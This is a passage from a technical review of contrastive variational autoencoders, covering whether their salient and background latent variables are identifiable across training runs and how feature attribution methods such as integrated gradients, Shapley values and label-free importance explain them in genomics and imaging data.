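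## Would another training run find the same latent variables?

The same cVAE, trained twice on the same data from different random starting weights, can fit equally well both times, but its first salient variable may mean something different in each run. Whether the meaning stays the same depends on identifiability, the property that the data determine the latent variables up to a stated class of transformations. So far, the theory for cVAEs covers the salient variables as a group, under conditions that real analyses may not meet, but not the individual dimensions, which are what people usually try to interpret.

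### Rotating the salient space

Suppose a trained cVAE has two salient variables, and s₁ happens to follow the severity of a disease while s₂ follows the dose of a drug. Now build a second model by rotating the salient space through 45 degrees:

s₁′ = 0.71 s₁ − 0.71 s₂

s₂′ = 0.71 s₁ + 0.71 s₂

In matrix form this is s′ = Rs. The second model's decoder undoes the rotation and then does what the old decoder did, so f′(s′, z) = f(Rᵀs′, z) and every patient's reconstruction is unchanged. The prior on the salient variables is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so s′ has the same distribution as s. The background data don't help distinguish the two models, because their salient values are all zero and rotating zero gives zero.

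The two models therefore assign the same probability to every possible dataset. But s₁′ goes up with severity and down with dose, so a list of the genes behind s₁′ would mix the genes for severity with the genes for dose.

The rotation doesn't change the distances between patients or a feature's total sensitivity to the salient variables, measured as the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to all of them. If a model has only one salient variable, no rotation is possible, and only the variable's sign is arbitrary.

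Linear factor models have the same problem. In Severson and colleagues' model, the salient loadings W affect the data only through the covariance WWᵀ, which any rotation R leaves unchanged because (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ. PCA removes this ambiguity by ranking perpendicular components by variance, which fixes them up to their signs unless two have equal variance. The result is reproducible, but there's no biological reason why severity and dose should affect gene activity in perpendicular directions.

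With nonlinear decoders, rotation is only the simplest of many possible transformations. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the function from latent variables to data can take any nonlinear form, independent samples of the data don't determine the latent variables, even when those variables are known to be independent of one another. Locatello and colleagues applied this to disentanglement in 2019, showing that without assumptions about the model and the data, no unsupervised method can guarantee that each latent variable will match one underlying factor.

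### The case for PCA-like axes

VAEs often produce more sensible axes than this argument suggests. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) explain why in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. They agree that rotation leaves both the likelihood and the general form of the evidence lower bound unchanged. But the usual encoder returns a mean and a variance for each latent dimension, but no covariances. If the encoder is more certain about s₁ than s₂, its uncertainty forms an ellipse aligned with the axes. Rotating the space tilts the ellipse, and the encoder can't represent a tilted ellipse without covariances. The rotated model therefore fits the data equally well but scores worse on the training objective.

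To see which axes score best, think of the encoder as adding noise to each latent value. The KL penalty makes precision costly, so training has to spend a limited budget of precision where noise would do the most damage. Rolínek and colleagues work through a linear decoder with latent variables x and y and three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² causes an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. If the budget fixes the product σₓσᵧ at 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error is 52.4. In general, the error depends on the product of the column lengths, which is lowest when the columns are at right angles. (The best rotation of this decoder would bring the error down to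 about 23.2.)

For a neural decoder, the same reasoning applies to the Jacobian at each sample. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, every optimum has a Jacobian with perpendicular columns. They also measured this alignment directly on dSprites, a set of simple shape images, using a score where zero means perfect alignment. An ordinary VAE scored 1.08, and a β-VAE, which gives the KL penalty more weight, scored 0.76. When they let the β-VAE's encoder use covariances, the score rose to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of random decoders. So the restriction on the encoder does seem to cause the alignment.

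A cVAE's encoders normally have the same restriction, so the same effect should apply to its salient variables, although Rolínek and colleagues tested only ordinary autoencoders and VAEs. But this doesn't guarantee that two runs will find the same variables. The result is local, so the directions can turn from one patient to the next while staying perpendicular. Dimensions with equal influence on the data can still rotate freely, as in PCA. The order and signs of the dimensions are also arbitrary, so the first salient variable in one run may be the third in another, with its sign reversed.

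Perpendicular axes are also not necessarily meaningful. On a disentanglement score from 0 to 1, the β-VAE reached only 0.33 on dSprites, compared with 0.12 for the version with covariances. If severity and dose act on many of the same genes, their true effects are probably not perpendicular, and the encoder's bias toward perpendicular axes would move the learned axes away from those effects.

### Does the background dataset fix the two blocks?

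In *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024) study the two blocks, *s* and *z*, rather than individual axes. They call a contrastive model subspace identifiable if any two decoders that produce the same target and background distributions also agree on the blocks, meaning that each model's *s* is a function of the other's *s* alone, and likewise for *z*. An analyst could then at least say that the salient variables together describe something the background lacks.

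Contrast alone does not secure this. Their counterexample has two background variables and one salient variable. Take any decoder f, and define a second decoder that turns the background pair through an angle of s before passing it to f:

f̃(z₁, z₂, s) = f(z₁ cos s − z₂ sin s, z₁ sin s + z₂ cos s, s)

Rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so the target data have the same distribution under both decoders. Background samples have s = 0, which rotation also leaves unchanged, so both decoders produce the same output for them.

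Suppose *z*₁ is age and *z*₂ is body size in the first model. In the second model, a patient has *z* = (1, 0), and we raise *s* from 0 to π/2 while holding *z* fixed. The corresponding coordinates in the first model move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the decoded patient goes from older than average to average age, and from average to large body size. A researcher would conclude that the disease causes these changes. Every patient has the same value of *s* in both models, so the encoder's output would not reveal the problem. Abid and Zou's total correlation penalty would not detect it either, because *s* and *z* are still independent in the second model.

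Lopez and colleagues then prove that the blocks are identifiable if both the true decoder and the learned one are continuous, injective and piecewise affine. Injective means that different latent values never give the same output. Piecewise affine means that the latent space divides into regions, and the decoder is a linear function plus a constant within each one. ReLU networks are piecewise affine. The decoder f̃ is not piecewise affine, because its angle of rotation changes smoothly with s.

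The proof starts from a 2022 theorem by Kivva and colleagues. It implies that if two such decoders produce the same target distribution, they differ only by an affine map of the latent space. This map has to preserve the bell curve, so it must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection:

new z = R₁₁z + R₁₂s

new s = R₂₁z + R₂₂s

Background samples have *s* = 0 in both models, whatever their value of *z*, so R₂₁ must be zero. A rotation matrix with zeros in that block must also have zeros in the opposite block, so R₁₂ is zero as well. This leaves only a rotation within *z* and another within *s*. The theorem therefore rules out mixing between *z* and *s* but does not resolve the ambiguity about severity and dose.

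Even a small ReLU decoder can fail the theorem's conditions. The one from the previous section, with outputs ReLU(s + z) and ReLU(s − z), is continuous and piecewise affine, but it isn't injective because it returns (0, 0) both for s = −1, z = 0 and for s = −2, z = 0. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (2026), which relies on the same theorem by Kivva and colleagues, notes that injectivity generally holds for networks of leaky ReLU units if no layer is narrower than the one before it. A leaky ReLU lets a small part of a negative input through instead of returning zero. The model in that paper uses ELU, a smooth alternative that isn't piecewise affine, so the theorem doesn't cover its decoder.

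The theorem also concerns exact equality between distributions. A large ReLU network can approximate a smooth function very closely and can presumably approximate f̃. With a finite number of patients, that approximation might fit the data about as well as the true decoder.

The type of data matters too. Lopez and colleagues extend the result from Gaussian noise to counts with Poisson noise or negative binomial noise of fixed shape. This is close to single-cell models, but doesn't explicitly cover the extra zeros in contrastiveVI. For binary data, they give counterexamples with two features. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that the ambiguity shrinks towards a rotation, but no further, as the number of binary features grows. This result applies to decoders that apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the latent variables.

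### Too many latent variables

The theorem assumes that the model has the right number of latent variables in each block. Nobody knows this number for a real disease, and users often choose a round figure such as 10.

In a linear model, choosing too many latent dimensions does not harm the separation between salient and background variables. The two covariance matrices determine the covariance each block must contribute, so extra dimensions only spread the same covariance over more columns. Lopez and colleagues prove that the true *s* is still a linear function of the fitted salient variables alone, and the true *z* of the fitted background variables alone. They suggest that this may be why linear contrastive methods don't use the penalties that neural ones do.

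A nonlinear decoder can use a spare salient variable to carry background variation. In one example, the data come from one background variable, z, and one salient variable, s, but the fitted model has a second salient variable, v. Its decoder takes the background part of a sample from z when s is zero or more, and from v when s is negative. Background samples have s = 0, so they always use z. Among target samples, v has the same normal distribution as z, so the fitted model produces the same distribution of data as the true one. If z represents age, the fitted model encodes age in a salient variable for the half of patients whose s is negative.

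A smooth switch, such as z cos s + v sin s, would work equally well. A ReLU network can't compute either version exactly, so the example shows only that nonlinear models can mix the blocks, not that the usual networks will. Lopez and colleagues used simulations to test whether those networks do.

They generated 1,500 target and 1,500 background samples with 150 count features each. The true decoder was a leaky ReLU network with five background and five salient variables. They fitted cVAEs from five random starting points and used linear regression to predict the true variables from the fitted ones. The regression can undo any rotation of the fitted variables, so this tests whether the cVAEs recover the background and salient blocks, not the individual variables within them.

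Their summary score, δ-MCC, is the average correlation for the matching blocks (true *s* from fitted *s*, true *z* from fitted *z*) minus the average correlation across the blocks. It is 1 for perfect separation. (The printed formula mistakenly has a plus sign, but subtracting reproduces the reported scores for Poisson data.) With the correct sizes, an ordinary cVAE without penalties scored 0.83 on Poisson data, and a plain VAE with ten latent variables, which they divided into two blocks afterwards, scored 0.74. On negative binomial data, the cVAE scored 0.83 and the plain VAE 0.39.

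They then made the salient block larger than it should be:

| Salient dimensions in the model (true number: 5) | δ-MCC | True *s* predicted from fitted *s* | True *z* predicted from fitted *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The last column accounts for nearly all of the decline. Fifteen unrelated predictors would reach a correlation of only about 0.1 by chance in 1,500 samples, so 0.59 reflects real leakage. The leakage runs only from background to salient. The fitted background variables predicted the true *z* equally well throughout (0.91) and the true *s* poorly (0.08). In effect, the model keeps the salient information and adds a copy of background information to it. This direction is worse for interpreting the salient variables, because age or the cell cycle would then appear among the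 supposed effects of the disease.

Choosing the right sizes is not always enough either. When Lopez and colleagues generated the data with tanh, a smooth, strongly curved function, instead of leaky ReLU, the score fell to 0.56 even with five dimensions in each block. This fits the theory, which requires a piecewise affine decoder, but they note that tanh also flattens out at large values and may have destroyed some of the information.

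### Penalties against leakage

Most work on leakage adds terms to the training objective. Weinberger, Beebe-Wang and Lee (2022), in *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive Latent Variable Models*, point to two gaps in the original cVAE. Training replaces the salient values of background samples with zeros, so nothing makes the salient encoder itself return zero for a healthy person. Training also doesn't require *z* to have the same distribution in patients and controls, although the model assumes it does.

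Their model, MM-cVAE, has a penalty for each gap. One pulls the salient values of background samples towards zero, and the other pulls the two distributions of *z* together. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples through the similarities within and between them. As the number of samples grows, it approaches zero only if the two distributions are the same.

One test of MM-cVAE used intestinal cells from mice infected with either *Salmonella* or a parasitic worm, with cells from healthy mice as the background. The type of infection should show up in *s* and not in *z*. With the original cVAE, a simple classifier identified the infection with 83 per cent accuracy from *s* and 90 per cent from *z*, so the background variables were more informative. With MM-cVAE, the figures were 95 per cent from *s* and 78 per cent from *z*. This is a clear improvement, though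 *z* probably still held a good deal of information about the infection.

Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues (2023), in *SepVAE*, object to the second penalty. Suppose the patients are young and old but the controls are all old. The distribution of age then differs between the datasets, and a model that has to match the two distributions of *z* may encode ageing in *s*. They instead penalise the mutual information between *s* and *z* to make them independent, which is also the purpose of Abid and Zou's total correlation term. By their account, Abid and Zou's code updated the classifier that estimates this quantity together with the rest of the network, which could make the estimate unreliable. SepVAE trains that classifier separately and adds a second one, which encourages salient values that distinguish patients from controls.

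In the autism experiment comparing MM-cVAE with SepVAE, a classifier predicted the scanning site from the salient variables of people with autism. Its accuracy was 41 per cent with MM-cVAE and 34 per cent with SepVAE, and lower is better because site is a nuisance variable. SepVAE's salient variables were also slightly better at identifying the diagnosis, with an area under the curve of 0.60 instead of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This is progress on a hard problem, but the salient variables still barely detect autism, so they offer little to interpret.

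The objection in the SepVAE paper may also apply to SepVAE. If all the controls are old, anyone young must be a patient, so the second classifier rewards the model for putting age into *s*.

Louiset and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the earlier results on celebrity photographs, where the target images show people in glasses or hats and the background images show people with neither. Weinberger and colleagues had reported that a classifier could tell glasses from hats using *z* with 81 per cent accuracy for the original cVAE and 58 per cent for MM-cVAE. Louiset and colleagues got 75 and 74 per cent, so most of the gap between the models disappeared. The two comparisons aren't identical, because Louiset and colleagues tested on held-out images, whereas the earlier evaluation used images the model had seen in training, and their version of the original cVAE had the corrected classifier.

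Lopez and colleagues compared penalties on their simulated data, where the right answer is known. All of these models had ten salient dimensions instead of the correct five:

| Training method | δ-MCC |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.66 |
| Original cVAE penalty | 0.69 |
| contrastiveVI penalty | 0.75 |
| Constrained dependence | 0.77 |
| Constrained dependence, balanced training | 0.80 |

The contrastiveVI penalty pulls the salient encoder's mean and variance towards zero for background cells, much like the first penalty in MM-cVAE. The last two rows show Lopez and colleagues' own proposal. Instead of giving a penalty a fixed weight, they set a ceiling of 0.05 on a measure of dependence between *s* and *z*, and the program adjusts the weight during training until the measure is within that limit. Balanced training also reweights the two datasets' lower bounds at each step, rather than simply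 adding them, so that improving one does not worsen the other. Balanced training alone, with no penalty, raised the score from 0.66 to 0.75, as much as the contrastiveVI penalty did.

The automatic weight is useful because a fixed one is easy to get wrong. With ordinary training, a dependence penalty with a fixed weight of 50 raised the score to 0.76, but a weight of 200 lowered it to 0.32. No one can compute this score on real data, so an analyst could make the separation much worse while trying to improve it.

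None of the methods restored the 0.83 to 0.85 that the models reached with five salient dimensions. Lopez and colleagues conjecture that independence helps make the blocks identifiable by limiting which decoders the model can learn. They don't claim that it is enough, and the rotating counterexample shows why it isn't. Newer image generators have the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which separates common from salient factors inside the image generator StyleGAN, trains regressors to predict the salient factors from the common ones and penalises the model when they succeed, because success means the separation is incomplete.

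Lopez and colleagues also used real data from an experiment in which Norman and colleagues switched on single genes or pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The target was 24,913 altered cells and the background 8,907 unaltered ones. The data covered 2,000 genes, and each latent block had ten dimensions. Lopez and colleagues clustered the cells by their salient values and compared the clusters with the biological pathways that Norman and colleagues had assigned to the alterations. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, their full method scored 0.34, contrastiveVI 0.30 and a cVAE without penalties 0.27. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.02, so the ranking of the first two is uncertain. The methods differed more clearly in how much the two blocks overlapped. When Lopez and colleagues predicted one block from the other, the average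 correlation was 0.28 for their method, 0.34 for contrastiveVI and 0.40 for the cVAE without penalties.

One group of altered cells, whose alterations promote cell death, stood apart in the background space even with the best method. Lopez and colleagues argue that because some unaltered cells die too, the alterations push cells along a direction in which the background already varies. No penalty should be expected to remove this separation, because altered and unaltered cells share that variation. The same would happen with a disease that speeds up normal ageing. Part of its effect would belong in the background variables *z*, and an analyst who looked only at the salient variables would miss it.

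### What would fix the individual axes?

*Statistical analysis of block structured latent variable models* (2026) helps explain why two datasets can separate the blocks but not the dimensions within them. It studies models in which the researcher specifies which latent factors appear in which blocks, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifiability. The condition fails when two factors appear in exactly the same blocks. By the same logic, comparing the target with the background can't distinguish severity from dose, because both are active in the target and absent from the background.

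More datasets could provide a guarantee if each alters the latent variables in a different way. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) divides a cell's latent variables into those that a perturbation doesn't affect and those that respond to it. Under its assumptions, the data determine the unaffected variables up to a linear map and the responsive variables individually, up to order and scale. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for cells measured at several times under different perturbations. These guarantees are much stronger than those for a cVAE, but they require enough distinct conditions. Lopez and colleagues mention related theorems that need as many interventions as there are latent dimensions.

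Some cVAE users already have such data but don't use it. Norman and colleagues' experiment covers more than 200 alterations, but a cVAE pools all the altered cells into one target dataset without using the labels that show which cell received which alteration. A set of patients with a single diagnosis may have no comparable labels.

Changing the prior might also help, because an isotropic Gaussian prior lets the latent axes rotate freely. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves identifiability for piecewise affine decoders when the prior is a mixture of Gaussians. The proof includes decoders that are not injective, which Lopez and colleagues' theorem excludes. However, it requires a mixture without symmetries, so the standard cVAE prior would not qualify. The result also concerns a single dataset and leaves an affine map undetermined, which can mix the axes.

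*CASL-VAE* (2026) is a contrastive model with a mixture of this kind. Each target sample belongs to one of several categories, and each category has its own bell curve in the continuous salient space. Because the model learns the centres of these curves, rotating them along with everything else would fit the data equally well, so the continuous axes are no more fixed than before. But a rotation doesn't move any patient to another category. If the categories correspond to disease subtypes, an analyst can ask what the patients in one category have in common without relying on the direction of any axis.

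## Which input features shape the latent representation?

Feature attribution methods can score how much each input feature contributes to the salient values that a cVAE's encoder returns for a patient or a cell. But they explain one number at a time, and the encoder returns a vector of unlabeled values. An analyst can explain each value separately, combine the values into one number and explain that, or explain how closely a sample resembles a chosen group. The last option suits a contrastive model best, though no published study appears to have applied it to a cVAE.

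### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Consider an encoder that computes one salient variable from the activity of two genes:

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the partial derivatives ∂s/∂x₁ and ∂s/∂x₂ at the patient's own values. A patient with x = (2, 1) has s = 1 and a gradient of (1, 1), so a small increase in either gene would raise s by the same amount. A patient with x = (1, 0.5) has a gradient of (0, 0) because the two values add up to less than 2, even though a large increase in either gene would raise s. Like the decoder's Jacobian, the gradient covers only small changes, so it can't show how a patient came to have a particular value of s.

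Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs a baseline x⁰, an input that serves as the point of comparison. The method moves from the baseline to the sample in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, give the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x; x⁰) = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂s(x⁰ + t(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dt

By the chain rule, these terms sum to the rate at which s changes along the line. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives s(x) − s(x⁰), so the scores add up to the difference in output between the sample and the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), s stays at zero for the first two-thirds of the line and then rises. Gene 1 therefore scores 2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.67 and gene 2 scores 1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.33.

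Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the main ingredient, a value function v(S) that represents the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

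where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. This is the average change in output when feature i joins the others, over all the orders in which the features could join. If an absent gene takes its baseline value of zero, neither gene can raise s alone, and s becomes 1 when the second gene joins. Each gene comes second in half the orders, so each scores 0.5.

Both sets of scores are correctly calculated and add up to 1, but they differ on whether gene 1 matters more. The methods are closely related. *PAUSE* describes integrated gradients as an Aumann–Shapley value, the counterpart of the Shapley value for quantities that can change gradually.

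An exact Shapley value for a model with d features requires the model's output for 2ᵈ sets of features. That is about a million sets for 20 genes and infeasible for 2,000, so analysts use approximations known as SHAP. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of these sets, while Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and the baseline. Deep SHAP passes differences from a reference input back through the network's layers.

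### What a score depends on

Suppose the average control has x = (1, 1), and use that as the baseline instead of (0, 0):

| Method | Scores with baseline (0, 0) | Scores with baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

Gene 2 now scores zero, with the same encoder and patient, because the new baseline is the average control, which has the same value for that gene as the patient. Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, including all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data and altered versions of the input, such as a blurred image. For gene counts, a baseline of zeros compares each cell with one that contains no RNA, which is rarely the comparison a biologist wants.

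The background dataset gives a cVAE a more useful baseline. Scores relative to controls show which input features separate a patient's salient values from a typical control's. An average over controls can be unrealistic, since the average of two cell types may not look like any real cell. Computing scores against many individual controls and then averaging the scores avoids this problem.

Shapley values also depend on how the analyst represents a missing feature. The analyst can fill in its value from the baseline, which can create combinations of gene activity that never occur in real cells, or average the output over samples that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which genes are not. Suppose the encoder uses gene 1 and ignores gene 2, but the two genes always have the same activity. Filling in from the baseline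 gives gene 2 a score of zero, while averaging over matching samples splits the credit equally because either gene's activity reveals the other's. Filling in from the baseline is therefore the better choice for learning what the encoder computes, even though it can create unrealistic combinations.

Even then, the scores describe the features the encoder uses to calculate s, not all the features that change with s. They resemble the filters of a linear method rather than its patterns. A gene that the disease strongly affects can score zero because the encoder gets the same information from other genes.

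### One latent unit at a time

We know what each of a classifier's outputs means, so we can choose which one to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, give the example of a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either risk, or of the difference between them. We can't choose this way in a latent space, because nobody knows in advance what any of its axes represents.

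The obvious approach is to explain each latent unit separately, using the encoder's mean for that unit. Fischer, Dony and colleagues (2021), in *Sfaira accelerates data and model reuse in single cell genomics*, did this for sfaira, a public collection of single-cell datasets and pre-trained models. They calculated the gradient of each unit in a model's compressed layer with respect to each gene, and proposed these gradient maps as a local substitute for PCA loadings. Together the maps form the encoder's Jacobian, which varies from cell to cell, so they combined the maps within each cell type.

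In data from the human oesophagus, related cell types had similar gradient maps. This is weak evidence that the maps are informative, because a smooth encoder will have similar gradients for any two cells with similar gene activity. The autoencoder and a linear model relied on gene sets of similar size for each cell type. Fischer and colleagues suggest that gradient maps could reveal when a model relies on only a small part of the genome. They also hope to match individual units to molecular pathways, but their results don't show such matches.

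The maps are also large. One of sfaira's autoencoders has 64 compressed units and takes every protein-coding gene as input, so its map contains more than a million gradients for each cell type. In the same study, linear models reconstructed held-out data about as well as neural ones across 35 human and 25 mouse tissues. A table of a linear model's loadings might therefore have been just as useful, although the comparison did not include contrastive models.

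Cancer researchers have used SHAP in a similar way. *CustOmics* applies Deep SHAP to each component of the latent vector and averages the scores over groups of similar samples. *Identification of cancer risk groups through multi-omics integration using autoencoder and tensor* uses Kernel SHAP to find molecular markers behind an autoencoder's latent variables. The 2021 model *XOmiVAE* uses Deep SHAP to explain both its tumour classifications and its clusters. *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin* recently adapted that model to a skin condition. It had only 12 samples and replaced Deep SHAP with a simpler score, partly because gradient-based attribution is unstable with so little data.

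### Disentangled units can depend on the same pixels

Explaining units separately would be most useful if each unit represented one underlying factor, which is the aim of disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether attribution could identify the factors in two kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE. Both have a setting, β, that strengthens disentanglement. The models had three latent units for MNIST digits and six for the simple shapes of dSprites. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 models of each kind at each of β = 1, 5 and 10, or 120 in total.

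One study used Gradient SHAP to score how much each pixel contributes to each latent unit, then measured the correlation between the saliency maps for each pair of units. If units specialise in different parts of the image, increasing β to encourage disentanglement should make their maps less alike. On MNIST the effect was weak, with a Spearman correlation of −0.15 between β and the similarity of the maps. On dSprites the correlation was +0.43, so the maps tended to become more alike as β increased.

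For each dataset, Crabbé and van der Schaar then examined the model with the most distinct maps, but even these maps were hard to interpret. One MNIST unit responded strongly to one image but not to a similar one. A dSprites unit depended on the inside of a square in one image and only on its edges in another.

They attribute this to different factors showing up in the same pixels. A network has to locate a square's edges to find either its position or its size. Suppose a bright bar has one pixel at its left edge and one at its right. Moving the bar to the right darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one (−1, +1), while widening it on both sides brightens both (+1, +1). These changes are perpendicular, so a network can tell them apart perfectly, but a map that shows only the magnitude of each pixel's effect would look the same for both.

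The same thing could easily happen with gene data. If severity and drug dose affect many of the same genes, even a perfectly disentangled cVAE could give two salient variables nearly identical gene lists. The signs and relative sizes of the scores would then be more informative than the names of the top-ranked genes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used β as the measure of disentanglement, but a high β can also make a VAE stop using some of its units, whose maps would then be mostly noise. Their explanation doesn't depend on the experiment, though, and it applies to any model in which two factors affect the same features.

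### Explaining the whole vector

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a natural target for attribution because it is a single number for each sample. *PAUSE* attributes this error to the latent factors to show how much each one matters to the reconstruction. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025) uses SHAP to assess whether an autoencoder captures differences between clinical groups when it reconstructs brain images. Jung and colleagues advise against using reconstruction error to explain the latent representation itself, because the error depends on the decoder as well as on what the latent variables retain. A further problem for a cVAE is that reconstruction also uses *z*, so genes related to age or the cell cycle would score highly too.

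Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution uses only the encoder f. They fix the representation f(x) of the sample they want to explain, and define a function of any other input x̃:

gₓ(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(x̃)

The function gₓ(x̃) is the inner product of the representations of x and x̃, so it is large when the two point the same way. An ordinary attribution method can explain gₓ at x̃ = x, and Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result label-free feature importance. For methods that are linear in the function they explain, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, this result equals the sum of the attribution maps for the individual units, each weighted by the unit's value fⱼ(x).

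Completeness determines what the scores add up to. For integrated gradients, they must sum to the difference in gₓ between the sample and the baseline:

Σᵢ bᵢ = gₓ(x) − gₓ(x⁰) = ‖f(x)‖² − ⟨f(x), f(x⁰)⟩

The scores therefore divide up the squared length of the latent vector, minus a constant that depends on the baseline. (The formula for integrated gradients in Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix starts the path at the sample instead of the baseline. This appears to be a misprint, since the scores would then have a different sum.)

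Now rotate the latent space with a matrix R. The new inner product is

⟨Rf(x), Rf(x̃)⟩ = f(x)ᵀRᵀR f(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation. The function gₓ has not changed, so neither have the scores. The same holds for swapping two axes or reversing their signs. A cVAE's training leaves rotations of this kind partly or wholly undetermined, so this removes one reason for two runs to give different gene lists.

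For example, suppose gene 1 alone determines severity, s₁ = x₁, and gene 2 alone determines dose, s₂ = x₂. For a patient with x = (2, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the maps for the two units are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Weighting them by the patient's salient values gives 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1), whose entries add up to 5, the squared length of the salient vector. After a 45-degree rotation, the unit maps become (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71), which mix the genes for severity and dose. The weighted sum is still (4, 1), but it doesn't show that the two genes belong to different factors.

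The sign of a score can also mislead. Suppose another patient has x = (−2, 0), with gene activity measured relative to controls. Gene 1 is less active than in controls, but its score is positive: (−2) × (−2) = 4. A positive score means that the gene moves the patient further in the direction the patient already lies, not that the gene's activity is high.

The weighting suits a cVAE better than an ordinary VAE. Zero in the latent space is the centre of the prior in both models, but a cVAE's decoder also receives zero as the salient value for every background sample, so the squared length of *s* measures how far the model places a patient from the controls.

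Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on a digit autoencoder, a heartbeat autoencoder and an image network trained by contrastive learning. They replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. In each case, replacing a few top features moved the representation much further than replacing random ones, and integrated gradients worked best. So the high-scoring features are ones that the encoder depends on.

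Encoders that had learned different tasks from the same digits, such as reconstructing them, removing noise or filling in missing parts, had saliency maps with correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the saliency scores, so it can't explain these differences. The encoders must have relied on somewhat different pixels.

RELAX, which Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed in 2021, is similar but uses the cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(x̃), which ignores the vectors' lengths. The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when x̃ = x, so its gradient there is zero. Instead of using the gradient, RELAX hides random parts of the input and measures how the cosine changes. For a cVAE, ignoring length would discard the patient's distance from the controls.

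### Newer methods for low-dimensional maps

Two methods from 2026 address the same problem for t-SNE and UMAP, which biologists often use to draw two-dimensional maps of their data. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP normally provides an encoder to differentiate, so Jung and colleagues train a neural network to reproduce the map, apply integrated gradients to each coordinate and add up the absolute scores for each feature. For a t-SNE map of immune cells from a cancer study, the top ten genes for B cells included the known markers CD79B and MS4A1. The top genes for natural killer cells included NKG7 and GNLY, even though these cells had no distinct region on the map.

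Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a network can reproduce a map without using the same features as the original method. A cVAE avoids this problem because it already has an encoder. Their method of combining coordinates by summing absolute values is less suitable, because the sum changes under rotation. A gene with unit scores of (1, 0) ranks below one with (0.6, 0.6), since 1 is less than 1.2. After a 45-degree rotation, the sums are 1.41 and 0.85, which reverses the order. Taking the square root of the sum of squares would give 1 and 0.85 before and after the rotation.

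Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, avoid training a network. For each sample, they take its nearest neighbours and fit a linear regression from differences in the original features to differences in map position. This gives an estimate of the local Jacobian J. They then factor it by singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, which finds the directions in feature space that move the sample furthest on the map. With vᵢⱼ as the weight of feature j in direction i, and λᵢ as the strength of that direction, the score of feature j is

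φⱼ = Σᵢ (λᵢ / λ₁) |vᵢⱼ xⱼ|

Rotating the map changes J to RJ = (RU)ΣVᵀ. This changes only U, which the score does not use, so rotation does not affect FADEx scores either (unless two singular values are equal, which makes the directions themselves ambiguous). Software can compute J exactly for a cVAE encoder, so the regression would be unnecessary. Meneses and colleagues tested FADEx on t-SNE, UMAP and two other mapping techniques, but not on VAEs.

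The factor xⱼ is a problem for contrastive analysis because it gives a gene with zero activity a score of zero, even if the loss of that gene defines the disease. Replacing xⱼ with its difference from the value in a typical control would be an easy fix.

The same factor weakens one of the tests. Meneses and colleagues created three clusters in 12 dimensions and shifted a different set of four features by 2 or −2 in each cluster. FADEx gave the shifted features the highest scores. But the other features had values between 0 and 1, so ranking features by the size of xⱼ alone would probably have produced much the same result.

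In a more convincing test, they removed the 15 highest-scoring of 64 pixels from images of the digit 0 and drew the maps again. The cluster of zeros broke up in both the UMAP and t-SNE maps, about as much as it did with a competing method that takes the clusters as input.

### Comparing a group with a foil

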